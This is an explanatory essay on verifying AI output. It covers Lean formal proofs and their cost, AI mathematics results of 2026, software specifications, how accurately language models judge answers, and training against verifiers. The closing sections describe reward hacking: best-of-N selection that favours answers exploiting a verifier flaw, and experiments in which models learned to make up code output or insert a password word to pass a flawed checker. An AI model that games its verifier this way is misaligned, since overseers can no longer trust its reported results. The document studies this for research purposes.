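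The checker therefore doesn't need to trust the author or follow the ideas. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, explains in *Asterisk* that mathematicians can work on the same proof without trusting one another or fully understanding one another's parts. If one of them makes a mistake, Lean reports an error. Outsiders can also check a company's proof without its cooperation. Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that researchers who want to test most other claims by an AI company have to ask for access, which the company can withdraw.

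An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the word `sorry`, and Lean will provisionally accept the rest. Anyone can use Lean to list the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals any such gap.

### What formal checking used to cost

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. The proof had about 300 pages of text and relied on extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After four years they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not certify all the calculations and had run out of energy.

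Hales then started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to write the proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He expected it to take about 20 person-years. The project finished in August 2014, and 22 people signed the 2017 paper that described it. Checking the numerical inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, so machine checking is not always quick. But most of the effort went into the years of writing a proof that a machine could check.

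In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported similar work on a program, the operating-system kernel seL4. An operating-system kernel is the core program that controls other programs' use of the processor and memory, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Klein's team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that seL4's C code behaves as a more abstract specification requires.

| Part of seL4 | Size | Effort |
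|---|---|---|
| Design and code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | about 4 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years |

The cost ratio was about 9. Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Excluding those nine years, the ratio was 5. The team expected the proof for another kernel of this kind to take about six person-years, which would make the ratio just under 3.

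The seL4 proof has more than 20 lines for each line of code. The corresponding ratio for a theorem is the "de Bruijn factor", the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human proof. Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why people have formalised few of the field's theorems.

Formalising ordinary mathematics was slow too. In 2005 the computer scientists Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. In 2023 Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles, learned Lean by formalising a ten-page proof of his own. He hoped to finish in a week but needed nearly a month, according to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. The hard parts went smoothly, but obvious steps took a surprising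 amount of work. For example, he had to find a library theorem to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3.

Later that month Tao invited volunteers to formalise a more important proof, which he and three colleagues had just posted. He divided it into pieces of about five lines, and Lean checked the contributions so he didn't have to. About two weeks later the work was nearly complete, and he was looking for tasks for the remaining volunteers. But, as another mathematician told him, his fame had attracted much of the help.

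### How AI changed the price

In 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many difficult proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager", according to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* by Galois, a software verification company. In February 2026 Kirov, who knew the basics of Lean, used two AI agents to complete three sections of a textbook in a weekend. He spent at most two hours at his computer and estimated that the work would have taken him ten times as long without AI.

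On 21 June 2026 Tao reported a larger change in a project that formalizes estimates from number theory in Lean. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), in recent weeks AI had been taking only hours to finish almost every task he set. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish the same tasks. The tasks involved results mathematicians already knew.

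By October the same speed was possible for new results. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim that waves can focus extremely sharply only briefly. The company had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. At the same time, OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which also has a Lean proof, and a physics result that experts, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing.

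The amount of money this saves is less clear. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considers OpenAI's 166-page September proof about the equations of fluid flow. He assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a textbook page. At 40 hours per textbook page, people would need 132,800 hours to formalise the proof. OpenAI needed 17 hours, which Cook describes as a saving of four orders of magnitude.

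But he is comparing people's working hours with the time that passed while OpenAI's computers ran. One of his readers estimates that the computing cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as 10,000 hours of a mathematician's work. On that estimate, formalisation became about 13 times cheaper. Cook's factor of 20 is a guess, and the reader gives no source for the computing cost.

Two cases from earlier in 2026 show how hard it can be to check AI systems' solutions without formal proofs. In February the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI systems answer ten research-level questions. The systems solved over half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it was hard to tell whether an answer was correct without expert review. Tao describes the response as chaotic,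 with many more plausible solutions than either experts or automated tools could readily check. A website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős later had the same difficulty. Its backlog of claimed solutions, previously one or two at most, grew to nearly twenty after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April.

Experts coped better with a single famous result. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians at several institutions reviewed the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper, according to Tech Jack Solutions. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts called the method "clever" and "elegant". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician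 who has long campaigned for Lean, asked whether anyone had formalised the counterexample and was told that nobody had, according to Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*.

Nobody could assemble nine experts for every result that AI systems now produce. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so if failures cost as much as successes, each of the 372 results cost about $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included.

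Only 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The other 216 or so would need nearly 2,000 readings if each received as much attention as the unit-distance proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although repairs are also common in human research.

The lower price also affects an argument about what journals should require. In the 2025 thread, Riehl proposed that mathematicians should not accept AI-written text as a proof until someone has formally verified it. Timothy Chow objected that this would encourage people to lie about using AI, because admitting it would commit them to months of work with a proof assistant. His objection is much weaker if an AI system can do the formalisation in a day, at least for authors who can afford to use one.

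### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Collas notes that no other machine certifies this either. A mismatch can be easy to miss. For example, Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that it never goes below zero, which makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − (a + 1) = 0 for every natural number a, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1.

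Simple mistakes also cause problems. Kirov's AI agents noticed some oddly worded statements in the Lean version of his textbook. When he compared them with the printed book, he found that they were typing errors.

Reading the statements is usually much less work than reading the proofs. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, a reader can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. One of the October results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Its paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines. The statement relies on the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library, which many people have examined and used. If a statement depends on new definitions,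 the reader has to check those as well, because an author could give a familiar name to something else.

People still have to do this reading. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The formal statement may also cover only part of what a paper claims. On 4 December 2026 OpenAI completed six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which states that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it under a stricter, smooth comparison. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and OpenAI's Lean proof shows that it is false. The papers also argue that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean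 proof does not cover this. The lead paper uses a different method from the Lean proof, so a mistake in the paper's argument would not affect the formal proof, and the formal proof does not establish that the paper's argument is right.

### Generating, verifying and digesting

Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means understanding it well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere. He writes that proofs were once scarce in mathematics but are becoming abundant, and that these three activities no longer proceed at the same rate. In the 2025 thread, he explained that human researchers gain insights from failed attempts and comparisons with earlier work, and that some of these insights influence how they write the paper. A machine-generated proof can lack such insights even if it is completely correct.

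Lean mostly helps with the second activity. Tao reported in June that the AI-written proofs in his project were hundreds of lines longer than human ones and contained redundant code, so reading and organising them had become the bottleneck. The article on his report also describes an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code had formalised. One step should have proved that A equals B, but the agent proved only that if A is zero, then B is zero. This was enough for the final theorem, so Lean correctly accepted the proof, but nobody could use that step to prove anything that needed the full equality.

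The papers that accompany AI proofs may not help much. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one such paper, on a problem in his field, explains the routine setup at length, then introduces the crucial idea in Section 4 as if it were obvious. He adds that a Lean proof doesn't give him any understanding.

Understanding affects what people can do with a result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He acknowledges that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data". The company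 asked three experts to lead the work of verifying and explaining the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. Two of them had helped propose the hypothesis.

AI can also make proofs easier to understand. One of the October papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have made prime numbers behave very strangely, do not exist. Within weeks mathematicians were publishing simpler versions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant one through conversations with an OpenAI model, and others used AI to simplify his further. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, rarely reads AI papers directly. He asks a model to explain the main ideas and then tries to fill in the details himself. The other October papers may get much less attention, because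 this problem was famous and many experts had spent years on it.

### Programs and their specifications

A common objection to software verification is that an exact specification is itself a kind of program. If writing the specification is as hard as writing the code, proving that the two agree only moves the difficulty into the specification. A reader of Cook's article says that verification checks whether programmers implemented what they wrote down, but not whether they wrote down the right thing.

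seL4 is evidence against the strong form of the objection. Its abstract specification is more than half as long as the C code, but writing it took only about 15% as much effort as designing and coding the kernel. The specification describes what each operation must achieve and leaves out many of the details that make the code fast. Comparing the two was also useful, because the work of proving that they agreed exposed 144 errors in the C code.

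The objection is weakest when a short condition covers complicated code. A program that compresses files may contain thousands of lines, but its main requirement is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Other requirements are the same for every program, such as not reading memory outside the area it has reserved. The designers of a programming language or checking tool can define such a requirement once for all programs.

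Some security properties are also much simpler than the code that must satisfy them. Marblestone gives the example of Cedar, the system Amazon Web Services uses for access permissions. Its developers use Lean to prove safety and security properties, such as that a rule forbidding an action overrides any rule permitting it. Cook similarly suggests proving that a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, can never create a liability above a stated limit. Neither proof requires a description of everything the software does.

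Short specifications can leave out something important. A compression program that returns every file unchanged meets the condition that decompression restores the original, but saves no space. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items that went in. Both omissions are easy to notice, but others are not. The original seL4 proof did not cover how long operations take, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out a secret. It also assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly.

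The objection is much stronger for software that consists mainly of detailed rules. A specification for a payroll program has to state the tax bands, the exemptions and the treatment of someone who changes jobs in the middle of a month. The code contains little else, so the specification may be almost as long as the code and take almost as much work to write. If the person writing the specification misreads the tax law, a program that follows the specification perfectly will pay people the wrong amount. A second person who writes the specification independently may catch careless mistakes, but both may misread the same clause.

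For some requirements, no one knows how to write a complete specification. "The summary is fair" and "the car never endangers a pedestrian" depend on judgments or on facts about the world that the program can't fully describe. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that the car brakes whenever its sensors report an obstacle within a certain distance, but that proof doesn't cover a pedestrian the sensors miss.

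When proofs take less work, specifications are easier to correct. If an AI system can write a program and prove it correct in an hour, its user can try the program, notice a condition missing from the specification and ask for another version. A proof of seL4's size took 20 person-years, which was too much work to repeat many times. An AI system can also draft the specification, but a person who relies on it still has to read it closely, since models also write incomplete answer keys.

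## How well language models check answers they cannot produce

Few answers come with a formal proof, so the verifier is often another language model. It may have to judge an answer it could not have produced. This can work only if the model has an accuracy gap, meaning that it judges better than it generates.

Davidson and colleagues separate three forms of the gap between producing answers and checking them. The factual form resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. The computational form appears in problems such as sudoku. In the aesthetic form, a person can recognise great prose but not write it. Similarly, some language models rate stronger models' text above their own but cannot match it. Aesthetic quality has no objective score. Davidson and colleagues ran their experiments on facts because facts, like calculations, have right answers, and because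 researchers can trace facts to particular sentences in the training data.

They suggest that the form of the answer explains part of the factual gap. A yes-or-no verdict is one choice between two words, while producing a name or a number takes several tokens, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong.

### Allowing for guesses

A yes-or-no question is also easier by chance alone. Someone who knows nothing about basketball can judge half of all proposed scores correctly by flipping a coin, but has almost no chance of producing the right score. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. If α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong,

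corrected score = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α).

A verifier that judges 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones correctly scores 35 points above the baseline when half the proposals are wrong. When only 10% are wrong, the baseline is 90% and the same verifier scores 5 points below it. It could still be worth using, because it would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 90% to 98%. Subtracting the baseline also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but an overseer may consider false acceptances worse.

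Davidson and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google check proposed answers to questions about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Half of the proposed answers were wrong. The last column of the table gives the score of a hypothetical model that judges correctly whenever it can produce the answer and otherwise guesses at random. If it can produce a fraction g of the answers, it scores g + (1 − g)/2.

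| Model | Answers produced correctly | Answers judged correctly | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Five of the six models score within two points of the coin-flipping model, so these averages are not evidence that the models can recognise answers they can't produce. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest raw gap, at 39 points, but its judgments were less accurate than coin flips would have been. Better evidence comes from cases where a model can produce almost no correct answers but still judges answers well above chance.

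### Learning and forgetting invented facts

Davidson and colleagues created such cases by making up 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight small models on these facts, using two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3. The training text stated each fact in ten wordings and contained no questions. After every pass through the text, the researchers asked the models to produce the answers and to judge proposed answers, some right and some wrong.

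All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. For a while, a model could judge the claims well above chance while producing almost none of the answers. More training passes usually closed the gap, though the smaller Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell steadily and didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

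The researchers then continued training the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented answers. Their ability to judge those answers declined more slowly and settled at a much higher level, especially in the larger models.

In another test, the researchers changed the answer to each fact in every training sentence about it. The models began to give the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Nothing in the training sentences indicated that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often omits this too. For example, a report about a new minister may not mention who has left. A model that correctly names the current minister may still approve an outdated claim.

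The tests on commercial models show a similar progression as the amount written about an event increases. The questions covered stock market results and lottery draws from 2002 to 2024, and people write far more about the stock market than about old lottery draws. For the most obscure events, models could neither produce nor judge the answers. With more coverage they could judge answers but not produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

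Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle. GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its average accuracy at checking was therefore 84%, compared with 75% for the coin-flipping model, a real but small gap of nine points. Suppose two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right. Asking GPT-5.4 for the score settles the disagreement half the time. If it judges each friend's claim separately, it accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither.

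The commercial models also had some trouble with superseded facts. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the American singles chart in a given week, they were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later. Longer reasoning didn't help much. GPT-5.4 produced no more right answers at medium effort than at low effort. It accepted more right proposals (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones (61%, down from 64%). Several models sometimes declined to state old lottery numbers, but none declined to judge a proposed set, even when their verdicts were no better than guesses.

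### Step-by-step mathematics

A long proof is harder to judge than a single fact because one bad step can ruin it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time write solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Human experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions and found 42% of the steps wrong, including those that relied on an earlier mistake.

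The researchers compared 29 models with the experts. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a model that accepts every step scores 50%. GPT-5 scored highest, at 86.5%. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 54.3%. Its published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Other weak verifiers also accepted nearly every step.

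Finding the mistake was harder than noticing that there was one. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 89.7% when it judged whole solutions but only 70.6% when it had to name the first wrong step.

The three models that wrote the solutions also graded their own work. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was larger than the share it had got right. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as capable as the generator. However, the comparison has the same weakness as the raw scores for facts. A model that approves all its own steps gets the same score for judging as for solving. The comparison also favors verification when most steps are wrong, since a model with only 30% of its steps right could score 70% for judging by rejecting them all.

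Newer models still accepted many wrong proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 888 expert-graded proofs that AI models had written for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. The table shows how well four of the tested models verified proofs and how often each could write a correct proof for a doctoral-level problem.

| Model | Doctoral-level proofs written correctly | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
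|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 78% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 96% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 94% | 51% |

These rates are for difficult cases, because the researchers kept proofs on which a smaller model had given conflicting verdicts over repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 rejected a fifth of the correct proofs, nearly always because it treated a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. It rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but gave an explanation that matched the experts' for only 55%.

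Kong and colleagues compared how well models write and check proofs, using 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. Models that wrote more correct proofs were generally better at rejecting wrong ones (rank correlation 0.78). They were hardly better at checking overall (correlation 0.21), because some of them also rejected more correct proofs. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, wrote correct proofs 36% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-5.5, yet had the higher overall score as a verifier. The best problem-solver may therefore not be the best verifier.

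The experts who supply the right answers for such tests don't always agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts used a 0-to-7 scale to mark 48 olympiad solutions that contained planted errors. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. But a model can lose points for disagreeing with a mark that another expert would also dispute.

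### What makes a mistake hard to catch

*Variation in Verification* examines how verification errors depend on the problem, the generator and the verifier. It tests GPT-4o and 14 open models, each as both generator and verifier, on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

Harder problems mainly led to more false rejections. The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected correct answers that differed from it. This happened in 39% of the false rejections on hard problems. In these cases, the model could not judge an answer more reliably than it could solve the problem.

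The main effect of a stronger generator was that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern. They had three models write solutions, and all three caught mistakes most easily in the weakest model's work.

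Suppose the weak generator is right 30% of the time and the strong one 70%, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers from either. With the measured rates of false acceptance, the screening formula shows that screening raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 56% for the weak generator, but only from 70% to 73% for the strong one. The strong generator's accepted answers are still more often correct, but nearly all of their accuracy comes from the generator rather than the screening.

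More capable verifiers helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o also made little difference when the generator was strong. The verifiers were all fairly weak by the standards of 2026, but verifiers also caught fewer errors from stronger generators in tests with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

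A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but an unchanged verifier misses a larger share of them, which is unfavourable for an overseer.

### Incomplete answer keys

The accuracy gap doesn't always favour verification. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues proposed that models may be able to generate impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. This would make models unlike people, who usually have to understand a subject before they can write well about it. Experiments with text and images supported the idea, though the results varied with the task and the models are now old. Davidson and colleagues think these tasks may involve different mechanisms from factual recall, and regard it as an open question when verification is more accurate than generation and when it is less.

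Developers increasingly use models to write answer keys and software tests for judging other models, including some that supply the rewards in training. This raises a related problem, because an answer key has to contain every acceptable answer. Writing one is therefore a generation task, even though people use the key to verify answers.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge answers with how well they list them, using lists of 15 words and simple rules such as "contains a double letter". A model either judged the words one at a time or listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both tasks from 0 to 1, deducting for valid words missed and invalid words included. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning switched off, scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing.

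The models understood the rules. Even the smallest Qwen model, which scored only 0.26 for listing, scored 0.999 when it wrote a short program for the rule and a computer ran the program on the words. Letting GPT-5.1 reason raised its listing score to 0.98, about the same as its judging score. The gap on these lists therefore comes from having to write out the whole set in one go, and it disappears if the model can apply a compact rule word by word.

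Many answer keys have no such rule behind them. When the four Qwen2.5 models wrote tests for programs from a description, the tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, although the same models were much better at judging individual programs. The tests caught about 94% or more of the wrong programs, but this means less because they also rejected most of the correct ones. In an audit of 164 sets of tests by one of these models, 70% ran properly but rejected a known-correct program because their expected results were wrong. Reasoning raised the share of correct programs that Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted from 49% to 79%. It didn't help GPT-5.1, whose share fell from 39% to 32%.

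Omissions are hard to find by reading an answer alone. Suppose the list is "letter, planet, coffee, garden, balloon" and the key for double letters contains only "letter" and "coffee". A reviewer who checks each entry in the key finds no errors, and has to redo the task on the original list to notice that "balloon" is missing. If the key wrongly included "planet", checking the entries would reveal the mistake.

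Models that reviewed such keys had the same difficulty. They flagged keys with a wrong entry 30 percentage points more often than keys with no errors. They flagged keys with a missing entry only 9 points more often than keys with no errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues screened software tests by running them on a program already known to be correct and discarding any set that rejected it. The sets that passed rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of sets passed, depending on the model that wrote them. Replacing wrong expected results with the known-correct program's output made many more sets usable, raising the share from 21% to 69% for one model. Both methods need a correct program, and writing one may be the task the tests were meant to help with. The low error rates also depended partly on style. Repaired tests rejected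 8% to 16% of correct programs written by unrelated models.

### The price of a better verdict

An accuracy gap does not measure the cost ratio. The two friends get a better result by asking GPT-5.4 to judge both of their basketball scores than by asking it for the score, but they need two queries instead of one. The expert grading for Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most 15 minutes to write a solution. The experts' verdicts were the most reliable available, but each took at least ten times as long as generating the solution, and an expert's time also costs much more per hour.

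More computation can also make models' checks more accurate, depending on how they use it. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, improved considerably when it reasoned for longer about each solution. A majority vote over as many as 16 short judgments made almost no difference, probably because the judgments were too brief and all missed the same subtle errors.

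Having a model judge a proof repeatedly works better when the instructions vary. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that small open models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning or quietly filled a gap in it and then accepted the proof. They had each model judge a proof 12 times, five times with a general instruction and seven with specialised ones, such as checking how the proof applies known theorems. The proof was accepted if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with or better than much larger models. It also made the verdicts more consistent, with three runs agreeing on 92% of proofs, up from 77%. The small model saves money only if each of its judgments costs less than a twelfth of one from the larger model.

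Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on expert grades, then had it judge each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if all eight judgments were favorable. Compared with a single judgment, this rule reduced the share of incorrect proofs accepted from 23% to 15%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. If the eight judgments had erred independently, the rule would have accepted fewer than one in 100,000 incorrect proofs and only about 19% of correct ones. The judgments evidently shared most of their errors, so using eight times the computation removed only about a third of the false acceptances.

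## Training a system against its verifier

A verifier's error rate measured on a fixed set of answers is reliable only while the generator stays the same. Developers also use verifiers to train generators, and this training changes the answers that the verifier has to judge.

### From verdicts to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each. Training then makes outputs with higher rewards more likely.

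1. The model writes several answers to one question, say eight.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight answers pass, each of them scores about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely.

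A wrong answer that passes the verifier gets the same reward as a correct one. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, their scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training requires many verdicts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) scored 256 answers at every step. At that rate, 400 steps require 102,400 verdicts, which would cost $51,200 if people made them at 50 cents each. Developers therefore mostly use programs or other models as verifiers and accept their errors.

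### The verifier's law

In 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- the verifier can check many solutions at once;
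- its verdicts closely track the real quality of a solution;
- it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One task was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement, so the task meets all five conditions. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

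Progress since then mostly fits the law. Formal proofs meet the first four conditions, and some of the most striking AI results of 2026 have been in mathematics. But a formal proof either passes or fails, so the fifth condition seems less important than the others. The law's prediction is also hard to refute. OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the open problems it attempted for the October release, but a defender of the law can reply that the rest may not be solvable.

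Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. He also notes that it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, and their results can't show how much worse AI would have done on such tasks.

The fourth condition needs the most qualification. If a verifier passes correct answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate f, a correct answer earns t − f more reward on average than a wrong one. Flipping 40% of rewards at random makes t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, so correct answers still earn 0.2 more. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only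 30%.

Some gains don't depend on the verdicts. Random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model's training data already included the problems. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works.

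### How selection finds a flaw

A verifier's random errors give a model nothing to learn. A flaw that the same kind of output always triggers is more dangerous, even if such outputs are rare. Best-of-N selection shows why, even without training. A model writes N answers, a verifier scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.9, while 69.9% are ordinary mistakes and score 0.2. The remaining 0.1% are wrong answers that exploit a flaw and score 1.0. The verifier looks excellent on single answers, because it gives a high score to only one wrong answer in 700. The user receives a correct answer if none of the N answers exploits the flaw and at least one is correct, which has probability

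0.999ᴺ − 0.699ᴺ.

| Answers per question (N) | User receives a correct answer | User receives an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Selection first improves the answers by finding correct ones, then makes them worse as it starts finding answers that exploit the verifier. The average score of the selected answers rises throughout, from 0.41 to 0.90 at N = 16 and 0.96 at N = 1,000, so someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the answers were still getting better.

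The effect is milder with a pass-or-fail verifier, because it can't score an exploit above a correct answer. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the screening formula gives the share of passing answers that are correct, and further attempts can't raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in tests of generated code. When they counted the harm from false acceptances, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

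Training can do more damage than selection because it changes how often the model produces each kind of answer. An exploit that starts out in one answer in a thousand can end up in nearly all of them.

### When training amplifies a flaw

Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was accurate except for a planted flaw. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and then make up the code's output. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only 0.6% of answers were correct at the end of training, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was accurate.

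When the password was "Certainly", the share reached 64.3% and stopped rising. The models put the word in front of mostly correct working, and once every answer passed, the rewards no longer improved their arithmetic. The models did not learn to use a password that worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the initial rate of false acceptance doesn't predict the outcome, because training can collapse even when that rate starts very low.

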